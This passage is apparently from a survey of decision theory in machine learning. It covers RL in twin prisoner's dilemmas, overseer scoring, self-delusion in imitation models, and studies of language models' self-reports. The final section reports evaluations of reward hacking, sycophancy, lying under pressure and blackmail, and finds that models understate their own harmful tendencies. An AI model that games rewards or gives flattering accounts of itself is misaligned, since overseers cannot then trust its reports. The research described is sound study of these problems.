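| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Defectors always score about 1.13 more than cooperators, so training reduces the share of cooperators. The average grade equals that share, so it falls too, until both copies defect and get 0.

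If all 16 responses cooperate, their grades are equal and the model doesn't change. A model that cooperates 99% of the time produces such a group about 85% of the time, so training starts slowly. But in nearly all the other groups, the update reinforces defection, so training preserves cooperation only if the model never defects.

### The Kimi K2.6 experiment

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, tests whether this pressure would also make a language model more favourable to CDT in general. The researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on 32 short scenarios, each a one-off prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market traders decide whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, each instance writes a haiku, and the model's score depends on which of the two haiku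 mention a river. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

At each training step, the researchers sampled 16 responses to every scenario and applied the group-relative update. They stopped after 70 steps and about 36,000 responses, when training had converged. In an example from the price scenario at the first step, Kimi reasoned that the other trader would reach the same conclusion as it did, and it held its price. At the last step, it again noted that the traders were the same model, but it slashed its price because that paid more whatever the other trader did.

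In half of the scenarios, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 instead of 2, which changes the best shared policy. Two copies that cooperate with probability p now each receive 9p − 8p² on average. This peaks at about 2.5 when they cooperate 56% of the time, compared with 1 if they always cooperate. The update still favours defection in every mixed group, so training leads away from both policies to a payoff of 0.

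The researchers then asked the model for its favourite decision theory. In 1,000 samples, it chose CDT 3.4 times as often as it had before training. Otherwise, it mostly chose FDT or a similar theory, and seldom EDT.

They also used 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a benchmark on Newcomb-like problems. After training, 24 answers had moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, 2 had moved the other way, and 1 had moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing only with CDT. The net movement from EDT to CDT was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT before training.

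These changes went well beyond the situation Kimi had trained on. Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, only 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and 3 involved a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates too). The remaining 3 were abstract, but so were both answers that moved towards EDT, so the benchmark provides little evidence that Kimi's abstract views changed. The evidence for that comes mainly from the question about its favourite theory.

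The wording of a question also made a large difference. Asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi agreed in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 after. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times both before and after training. Its reasoning suggested that the mention of LessWrong led it back to the arguments for cooperating. The training clearly made causal arguments more persuasive in many contexts, but it is hard to call this a conversion to CDT.

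The researchers are cautious about extending the result to commercial models. They used one model and very simple scenarios, and they chose a design that would make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train production models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general training with several agents might create similar pressure, and models could receive far more of that training, but the pressure could be much weaker and noisier, and other training might easily override it. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in practice.

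### What the update holds fixed

Some readers of the Kimi note thought that a training method that reduces the average reward must be badly broken. One reply was that the trained model performs better against any fixed opponent. The payoff formula, 2y − x, shows why each side is partly right. If y stays the same, lowering x by 0.1 raises the payoff by 0.1. If the copy changes too, y also falls by 0.1 and the payoff drops by 0.1. The update accounts only for the first effect.

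Training still favours defection on average if the developer reinforces each response by its raw score instead of comparing it with its group's average, though with more random variation. For example, if the model cooperates 90% of the time, the expected score is 0.8 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting. Bell and colleagues prove their theorem only for value-based learners and leave methods that adjust the policy directly to future work. But the same argument applies to those methods when they treat the copy as part of the environment.

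Training could instead reward each copy with the pair's combined payoff. Two cooperators would each receive 2, a cooperator and a defector would each receive 1, and two defectors would receive 0. Cooperating then adds 1 to a copy's reward whatever the other copy does, so the ordinary update favours it. This would prevent mutual defection, but it might not make the model more inclined towards EDT. A causal agent that cared about the combined payoff would also cooperate, so training wouldn't have to reward evidential reasoning to produce cooperation.

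Another alternative is to select whole policies, as in evolution strategies, where the developer makes many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and moves the model towards the versions that score best. Suppose one version cooperates 60% of the time and another 40%, and each plays against a copy of itself. Their average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so selection favours the more cooperative version. But if both versions play against the same fixed opponent, the less cooperative one scores higher. A reader of the Kimi note made a similar point about competition between models. Defectors may do better within each population of copies, but populations with more cooperators do better on average and could spread if developers keep the highest-scoring models.

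Random changes to the weights could have a similar effect within a single training group. Consider a Newcomb problem in which a one-boxer receives 10p − 1 and a two-boxer receives 10p, where p is the chance of one-boxing under the weights that produced the response. If every response comes from the same weights, two-boxing is better by 1. Now suppose half the responses come from weights with p = 0.8 and half from weights with p = 0.2. One-boxers come mostly from the first set of weights, so their average p is 0.68 and they receive 5.8 on average. Two-boxers have an average p of 0.32 and receive 3.2. An update based on these averages could reinforce one-boxing. With a smaller difference, such as p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, two-boxers would still receive more, 4.8 compared with 4.2. When the weights vary, an act is evidence about the policy that produced it, much as an evidential agent's act is evidence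 about its own cooperation rate when it doesn't know that rate.

Bell and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the learner estimates the value of each policy instead of the value of each act under its present policy. In the version of Newcomb's problem above, it would learn that a policy's value is 5 + 5p and choose p = 1. They note that earlier studies usually found that such learners chose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. It is unclear whether this approach is practical for large systems. Other researchers have changed how the learner treats uncertainty, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

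### When an overseer scores the act

So far, the reward has come directly from the game, but it can also come from a person or program that judges what the learner did. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies agents that try to maximise the score an overseer gives them. The agent uses one decision theory to predict its score, and the overseer may use another to calculate that score, which is an estimate of how good the outcome is.

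Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the original 90% predictor, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes. The overseer scores one-boxing higher if it conditions on the act, and two-boxing higher if it treats the act as an intervention. The agent's act causes its score, so causal and evidential agents both choose whichever act scores higher under the overseer's decision theory.

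If the overseer waits and counts the money before scoring the agent, the score does not depend on the overseer's decision theory. The agent still has to predict how much money there will be, and it uses its own decision theory to do so.

| What the overseer sees | Causal agent, overseer who conditions | Evidential agent, overseer who intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the act | One box | Two boxes |
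| The money | Two boxes | One box |

After the agent has taken one box, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that the agent has probably won $1,000,000, so the accurate score is the conditional one. But accurate scores will teach the agent to take one box, which the overseer considers irrational. To teach the agent to take both boxes, the overseer has to give scores that it knows are poor estimates of what the agent won.

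Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory should have it assign the score before it learns anything new about the outcome. This makes the score less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the outcome, the designers need to make the two theories agree.

Oesterheld's analysis assumes a single decision and an agent that already has a model of the world, and it leaves open which theory describes existing learning algorithms. The later theorem on ratifiable policies partly answers this for value-based learners that receive the actual payoff. Even a value-based learner would take one box if an overseer scored its acts by conditioning on them and always assumed the predictor was 90% accurate, because those scores don't change with the learner's policy.

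However, an overseer who conditions doesn't always reward cooperation between copies. If the overseer believes that two copies nearly always choose the same act, it scores cooperation higher and trains the model to cooperate. But if it has measured the model's exact cooperation rate, and the copies choose independently at that rate, it gives the same scores as an overseer who intervenes, so it trains the model to defect.

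## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

A learner can also learn behaviour without reward, by training to predict what an expert will do next. A sequence model gives a probability to each possible next item, based on the items so far. Language models do this for text, and developers can train similar models on records of people driving or guiding robot arms. To make such a model act, developers sample an action from its prediction of the expert's next action, add it to the record and repeat.

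In records of expert behavior, an action is often evidence of something the expert knew but the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that a model trained on such records will treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence, even when it acted without that knowledge. The paper calls the resulting mistakes self-delusions.

### The prize and the frog

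In the smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The records show only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every record ends with a prize.

Now the model has to choose. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 and happens to pick box 1. If it conditions on its own pick,

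P(prize in box 1 | picks box 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model would have assigned just as high a probability to box 2 if it had picked that box. If it treats its pick as an intervention, the pick provides no evidence about where the prize is, and the probability correctly stays at 0.5.

The 1 and 0 in this formula are the expert's chances of opening box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. For a model that is guessing, both chances are 0.5, and Bayes's theorem gives (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. So conditioning does no harm if the model represents itself accurately. The delusion comes from treating the expert's accuracy as the model's own, which in Sjölander's terms is a mistake in the agent's subjective model. The example is therefore no objection to EDT, since an evidential agent conditions on everything it knows, including that nobody has told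 it where the prize is.

A model that can see where the prize is makes no mistake either way, because its pick then provides no further evidence about what is in the box.

Treating the pick as an intervention requires knowing the causal order. Suppose somebody puts the prize in whichever box the player chooses. The records would look the same, but picking box 1 would cause the prize to be there, so the right probability that it is in box 1 would be 1. A model can't determine from the records alone whether the expert found the prize or caused it to be there.

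### Why the mistake can last

Ortega and colleagues also simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses among five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator has all this information except which arm is best.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it conditions on the pull, the odds that arm 3 rather than any given other arm is best rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The loss then divides them by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The odds therefore double, although the only real evidence was against arm 3. If the imitator treats the pull as an intervention, the odds fall to a third of what they were.

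Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the imitator pulled a wrong arm 19 times in one run, favoured a different wrong arm in another, and found the best arm in the third. With intervention, it tried more arms early on and came to favour the best one in all three runs.

Six short runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic shows that the error can persist. An imitator convinced that a wrong arm is best pulls that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10%. In geometric average, each round its own choices multiply the odds for the wrong arm over the best one by about 2.4, while the payments divide them by only about 1.5. The imitator therefore tends to become more certain of the wrong arm as it gains experience.

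The same mechanism could affect conversation. Ortega and colleagues begin with an imagined exchange in which a customer keeps telling a fast-food system that tacos are on the menu. The system agrees each time, but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. As an invented example, suppose the system learned from transcripts in which staff are right about the menu 99% of the time and customers 90%. It guesses cheeseburgers at random, and a customer says tacos. If it gives its guess the weight of a staff member's statement, the odds are 99/9, or 11 to 1, in favour of cheeseburgers. If it gives the guess no weight, they are 9 to 1 in favour of tacos. Training later models on such conversations would reinforce the error.

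Prompting a model for a good result can cause a related mistake. Suppose a bold act earns 10 in good weather and loses 100 in bad weather, a cautious act earns 0, and good and bad weather are equally likely. A developer labels each record with its final score and prompts the model to continue a record labelled 10. Only bold acts in good weather earned 10, so the model acts boldly. But the choice of label doesn't affect the weather, so the bold act still loses 45 on average.

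These errors matter less when the model's observations reveal the hidden facts. A system that can see a photograph of the menu has little use for its own earlier guess. Ortega and colleagues think many practical tasks are like this.

### The Bayesian control rule

An earlier proposal for avoiding the mistake comes from Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. They imagine a designer who has a controller suited to each possible environment but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. Each controller combines a hypothesis about the environment with a policy for acting in it, and they call this combination an operation mode. The agent is in effect unsure which controller it ought to be. Under their Bayesian control rule, it does the following:

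1. It draws an operation mode at random, using its current weights as probabilities.
2. It acts as that mode would act.
3. It observes the result and updates the weights, then draws again.

The update is

new weight ∝ old weight × P(observation | mode, action)

A naive agent would also multiply by P(action | mode), and so would become more confident in the modes that made its own action more likely.

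Ortega and Braun derive both agents from the same goal, which is to deviate as little as possible from the right controller, on average over the possible environments. They measure the deviation as the number of extra bits needed to encode what happens. The best solution is the naive agent if actions count as ordinary data, and the only solution is the Bayesian control rule if actions count as interventions. *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) describes the aim as predicting observations from the actions that cause them.

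They explain the difference with a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number and uses her model to simulate the second. She wouldn't treat the simulated number as new evidence about the source. But if the source then uses her number to produce a third, she needs the second number to interpret the third, even though the second by itself is still not evidence about the source.

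The rule doesn't guarantee that the agent finds the right controller. Two hypotheses may agree about everything the agent sees under one policy and differ only in situations it would reach under another. If the agent never follows the second policy long enough, it can't tell the hypotheses apart. Ortega and Braun prove convergence only under extra conditions.

Imitating an expert also works badly when the agent must give up some reward to get information. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog is worth −1, and the agent can give up 0.1 to look before it chooses. An expert who already knows where the prize is would never do this, so an agent that always imitates such an expert won't either. It averages 0, when it could average 0.9 by looking first.

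### Training a model to discount its own choices

The Bayesian control rule needs an explicit list of hypotheses, which a neural network usually doesn't have. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method that gets a similar result:

1. The trainer sets a task and tells the expert the hidden fact, but doesn't tell the model.
2. The model predicts the expert's next action, and then samples its own action from that prediction.
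3. The trainer adds the model's action to the record, and the expert reveals what it would have done instead.
4. The trainer penalises the model for giving the expert's action too low a probability.
5. The model predicts the next observation, and the trainer penalises it for giving the actual observation too low a probability.

The fourth step is called counterfactual teaching, because the expert's action didn't happen, and the fifth is called factual teaching. In the two-box game, the model picks without knowing where the prize is, so it finds a frog in half its training games. It therefore learns that its own pick is right half the time.

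An older method called DAgger also collects an expert's advice on what to do in situations the learner has reached. It is meant to cover situations missing from the expert's records, and it helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion, however, would occur even in a model with unlimited data and perfect predictions if the hidden fact stayed hidden.

The main limitation is that the expert must be present during training. Suppose a developer has only old records of the five-armed game. In one record the expert pulled arm 1, but the model samples arm 3, so the record can't show what would have happened after arm 3. The developer can't switch to a record in which the expert pulled arm 3, because arm 3 was the best arm in 60% of those games. A larger collection of records would have the same bias. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021.

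Standard reinforcement learning instead avoids the problem by keeping the agent out of the model of the environment, so the agent's actions never count as evidence about hidden facts.

### Evidence from one act or from a whole policy

An agent that acts more than once has to decide which of its acts to count as evidence: those it has already performed, the one it is considering, or those it would perform later. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, EDT has two natural versions for repeated decisions and CDT has one. They differ in how the agent predicts its next observation:

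action-evidential: P(observation | history, next act)

policy-evidential: P(observation | history, next act, later acts under the policy)

causal: P(observation | history, do(next act))

Here "do" marks an intervention. CDT has no separate policy version because intervening on later acts gives no evidence about hidden facts and can't affect an earlier observation.

| | Past acts | Next act | Later acts |
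|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Evidence | Evidence | Not evidence |
| Policy-evidential | Evidence | Evidence | Evidence |
| Sequential causal | Evidence | Not evidence | Not evidence |
| Bayesian control rule | Not evidence | Not evidence | Not evidence |

This version of CDT therefore doesn't protect an imitator from self-delusion. With a model learned from the expert's records, a causal agent choosing a box would give its pick a 0.5 probability of being right. At its next decision, the pick would be part of its history, and if the agent hadn't yet seen inside the box, it would be certain that the pick was right. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* sets such cases aside because it studies problems that arise in planning, not those that come from a poor model. It assumes that the model is accurate in the ways relevant to the agent, though not in every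 detail. For example, the model gives every action some probability, even those the agent's policy rules out.

A story about a parasite distinguishes the two evidential versions. Half of all agents carry the parasite, which causes an illness worth −10 unless they pay a doctor 4 to remove it. Without treatment, 80% of carriers fall ill at once. The other carriers and all healthy agents meet a kitten. Petting it is worth 1, but carriers pet kittens 80% of the time and healthy agents only 20%. Petting would be such strong evidence of carrying the parasite that both kinds of evidential agent would decline.

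The action-evidential agent expects that if it skips the doctor, it will fall ill at once with probability 0.4. If it met a kitten and declined to pet it, its chance of having the parasite would be only 1/21. Its expected loss from skipping the doctor is therefore 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10/21 ≈ 4.3. This is more than the 4 it would lose by seeing the doctor, so it sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent also counts its future refusal as evidence:

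| Without the doctor | Chance | Chance that the second choice is "no" | Chance given "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill at once, no kitten | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Carrier, meets a kitten | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Healthy, meets a kitten | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The agent puts its chance of having the parasite at about 35%, so it expects to lose only 3.5 by skipping the doctor, and it stays at home. But its policy doesn't affect who has the parasite. If half of such agents are carriers, they lose 5 on average by staying at home. A causal agent values skipping the doctor and petting the kitten at −4.4, so it also sees the doctor and accepts the loss of 4.

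The result depends on an odd detail of the model, which gives an agent that is already ill a second choice and a 50% chance of choosing "no", even though it has no kitten to pet. If such an agent always chose "no", the policy-evidential agent would put its own chance of having the parasite at 51% and go to the doctor. The example shows that the two versions can disagree, but this disagreement is fragile.

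The two versions also value plans differently in a Newcomb problem where the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the plan "look, then take one box whatever is there" is worth $990,000 under the policy-evidential rule, because the later one-boxing is already evidence that the million is there. The plan is worth only $500,000 under the action-evidential rule. But the policy-evidential agent can't follow the plan, because it would take both boxes once it had looked. Both agents therefore refuse to look and take one box.

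### When one's own actions are good evidence

A model's action can carry information if it draws on knowledge that the model can't otherwise use. Suppose its training leads it to favour one of two boxes, and the favoured box holds the prize 70% of the time. If the model picks the favoured box with probability 0.7, its pick is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it later sees only which box it picked, it should give that box a 0.58 probability of holding the prize. Giving it 0.5 would ignore the evidence from its pick, and giving it 1 would be self-delusion. If the model can still work out that it favoured box 1, its pick adds no information, and box 1 has a 70% chance of holding the prize whichever box the model picked.

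An action is also evidence about other agents that choose in the same way. According to Meulemans and colleagues, agents can be similar because they share an origin, as when developers build several from one base model, or because they arrive independently at the same solution to a problem. In these cases the agent's own behaviour is correlated with what the other agents do, whereas the imitator's correlation came from somebody else's behaviour.

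### Agents that include themselves in their world-model

Work on universal agents shows what an agent would need to learn these correlations correctly. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans the best response. AIXI is not part of any environment it considers, so it learns nothing about the world from its choices until it observes their results.

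Researchers have since designed versions that predict their own actions. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, and its actions change only its beliefs about its policy. It can therefore learn its own habits without drawing conclusions from them about the prize, but it also can't learn anything about a copy from its own choice. Joint AIXI uses one set of hypotheses to predict both actions and observations, but none of these hypotheses describes Joint AIXI's own behaviour, and it fails to learn some sequences.

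Meulemans and colleagues also use a single set of hypotheses, each describing a whole universe that contains the agent. They prove that the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth if it gives some weight to the universe it inhabits. This condition, which they call a grain of truth, is hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses, so adding a hypothesis that describes the behaviour can change that behaviour. They construct suitable sets using idealised devices such as reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

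The imitator with five slot-machine arms lacks a grain of truth because all five of its hypotheses describe someone who knows which arm is best, and none describes someone who is guessing. Adding that missing hypothesis can correct the delusion if the agent gets feedback. Suppose an agent plays the two-box game repeatedly and considers two universes, one where its picks are right 90% of the time and one where they are right 50% of the time. It starts out 90% sure of the first. After five prizes and five frogs, its odds for the first universe are 9 × (0.9/0.5)⁵ × (0.1/0.5)⁵, or about 0.05 to 1, so it is about 95% sure that it is guessing. It still conditions on its picks, but gives them close to the right weight.

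A preference for simple universes also leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. One program running in two places takes less information to describe than two unrelated programs, so the agents give extra weight to universes that contain similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this always creates some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment. The correlation may be too small to affect a decision. For example, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, cooperating has to raise the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 0.5 before EDT favours it.

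Planning for an unlimited future is impractical, so they also describe agents that compare only their next few actions and use their self-model to predict what they will do afterwards. As the self-model learns to predict these improved choices, its forecasts include some planning, so the agent in effect looks further and further ahead. Its choices therefore depend on the accuracy of the self-model. An agent that wrongly expects to blunder after a good move may avoid the move and never find out that it would have played well.

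Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as an idealised model of systems that use one network to predict both actions and observations. They point out that developers usually start with such a network and then train it with rewards, without using its predictions of the future to guide that training. Their convergence theorems therefore don't directly apply to systems trained this way.

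## How accurately language models report their own dispositions

Demski's smoking robots had no way to examine their own preferences. A language model seems better placed, because anyone can ask it what it would do and why. If its answers were accurate enough, they could serve as a tickle, and its act would then provide little further evidence about whatever shaped the choice. Researchers have been testing such self-reports since at least 2024, and some of the results seem to contradict each other.

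### What a self-report has to add

A self-report can be right most of the time and still be useless as a tickle. Suppose that 90% of AI systems are disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and do so nine times out of ten. The other 10% are disposed to take both, and take one box only one time in ten. The predictor knows each system's disposition and fills the opaque box for those disposed to take one. With these invented numbers, a system that doesn't know its own disposition gets good news from taking one box:

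| Self-report | How often it is right | Chance of the million, given one box | Chance of the million, given both | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Every system reports that it usually takes one box | 90% | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Each system reports its own disposition with 90% accuracy, and this one reports one-boxing | 90% | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.099 |

To work as a tickle, a self-report has to vary with the disposition of the system that gives it. It must therefore provide information that the system couldn't infer from what such systems usually do. If every system gives the same report, that report is only a guess about AI systems in general, and it leaves the gap between causal and evidential decision theory unchanged.

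### Predicting the next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about replies they had not given. For example, if a prompt asked a model to continue a number sequence, the self-prediction question might ask whether its reply would be even or odd. Another self-prediction question asked whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked each answer by running the original prompt separately.

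Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common reply. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's average accuracy on unseen datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues mainly tested whether one model could learn to predict another's behaviour as well as that model predicts its own. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 70B on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama was still 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting itself, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its self-predictions followed the new behaviour.

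A tickle doesn't require self-knowledge that outsiders lack, because a fact can screen off an act even if outsiders know it, as long as the agent knows it too. But the advantage over a trained outsider is good evidence that the self-predictions weren't just guesses about language models in general.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict properties of its own replies by self-simulation, which means computing the reply internally and then reading off the property. Self-simulation gives an agent an act credence but doesn't identify a motive. For an agent that samples its acts at random, an accurate act credence would be enough, as in the earlier proof about mixed strategies. However, the experiment succeeded only on simple tasks. The models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, so they might also struggle to predict a choice made after pages of reasoning.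 Training in self-prediction also didn't make them better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Reporting what drives a choice

Reports about preferences are closer to Eells's metatickle than predictions of single replies are. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of broad tendencies, such as seeking or avoiding risk. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that those models could then describe their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation hinted at these tendencies.

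Plunkett and colleagues tested for more detailed knowledge. They invented 100 characters, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and chose whichever option scored higher. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

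They then estimated each model's weights from a fresh set of its choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relationship.) Versions of the models without the trained preferences gave reports that correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. After further training on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This further training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models.

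In the gene example, r was the probability that a yes-or-no report about one desire was right, so it isn't directly comparable to these correlations. Half the population had the desire and reports erred equally in both directions, so an accuracy of r corresponds to a correlation of 2r − 1. EDT favoured smoking only above an accuracy of 98.4%, which is a correlation of about 0.97. Attribute weights are not yes-or-no facts, so we can't convert 0.54 back into an accuracy, but we can calculate how much uncertainty the report leaves. If the agent predicts its weights from its report with the best straight line, a correlation of 0.54 leaves the typical error at 84% of what it would be without the report, since √(1 − 0.54²) ≈ 0.84. A correlation of 0.75 leaves it at 66%. In both cases, choosing a condo would still teach the agent a good deal about what it wants.

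A model can also learn to act on preferences before it can report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its own choices with a correlation of only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. The early copy resembles one of Demski's robots, since it acts reliably on preferences that it can barely describe.

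The smaller Qwen3 models never reached the later stage. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good choices, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with those choices. A model's consistent behaviour therefore doesn't show that it can describe that behaviour.

### Does the report describe this model or AI in general?

In these experiments, the researchers had trained the preferences in or trained the models to predict themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, instead asked whether models know the dispositions they already have. They used nine behavioural evaluations, covering:

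- demographic bias
- sycophancy
- exam knowledge
- reward hacking (choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points)
- misuse of tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking company policy as an airline agent
- handing a customer over to a human in the same airline test
- harmful acts such as blackmail

Six of the twelve entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each run with and without reasoning.

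Each evaluation has several conditions, which in the sycophancy test are exam subjects. For each subject, the researchers measured how often the model dropped a correct answer after the user disagreed, and asked the model to predict this rate. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations. A model that predicts the same rate for every condition scores zero. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted 0% for every subject.

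| Information available | Who answers, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The same record | Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst | 0.28 |
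| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (the researchers average the rates) | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself didn't. With the exact items in view, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. The 0.35 may be partly due to averaging, which cancels out individual models' errors. Blandfort and Pawar avoided that complication in another comparison, which matched each model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models.

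The models may have failed because they had nothing distinctive to know about themselves. This is nearly true for exam knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation is specific to the individual model. In the airline tests, that share is about 97%, so failure there is stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge. That evidence is still limited, because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction and the researchers scored only seven conditions.

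The most useful figure for screening off is how much information a self-report adds once we know how other models behave. Blandfort and Pawar measured this with the partial correlation between report and behaviour, controlling for the average of the other models. It was 0.04 for direct self-report (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.14) and 0.12 for self-prediction with the exact items (interval 0.05 to 0.20). A direct self-report is therefore close to the uninformative report in the Newcomb example, which every system gave and which left the gap at 0.488.

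The measure tests whether a model knows in which situations it is more likely to misbehave, but not whether it knows how it compares with others. A model that knew it was 10 points more sycophantic than other models in every subject would score no higher for knowing this. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs that kind of comparison, so the study doesn't rule out useful self-knowledge.

The frontier models' direct self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models. The estimated difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so the frontier models' self-reports could still be modestly better.

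### A bias towards flattering answers

Asking a model about itself did change the level of its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rates 0.15 lower on average than those they gave for AI agents in general. Showing them the exact items reduced this difference to 0.09. On the exam, where a high rate is good, models put their own rates higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance. One of those claims, that models would understate harmful behaviour, also held.

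A constant error doesn't affect correlation, so an agent's reported rates could correlate perfectly with its actual rates and still all be wrong. Such errors matter most under CDT in cases like the psychopath button, where Paul may press because he underestimates his own chance of pressing.

An agent that knew the size of a constant shift could correct for it. Blanket denial is harder to correct, because if a model reports 0% in every situation, adding a correction can't recover the differences between situations. In the test of tool misuse, models gave the same denial whether they were asked about themselves or any other named model, but their answers about AI agents in general still varied with the situation.

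### Stored facts and access to the process that decides

Models can report random preferences about condos but not their own tendency to give in to users. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that this is partly because the two are different kinds of fact. A weight on ceiling height affects every choice Macbeth makes, whereas a rate of giving in summarises many separate conversations, and the model may never represent it while producing any one reply. When they repeated the training of Binder and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

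A model that reports correctly about condos might also be recalling a stored fact. Training on Macbeth's choices could have taught the model to describe Macbeth's tastes as well as to act on them, without giving it any access to its own decision-making. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. Singh and colleagues call a report introspection only if it meets two conditions. The report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input, and it must come from a representation of those states, not just from the states themselves. They think self-simulation can meet the first condition but not the second.

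Some reports that look like introspection don't require any special access to the model's internal state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues on whether a model can report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Another model could judge the temperature just as well from the text. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem when models predicted labels computed from their own activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better.

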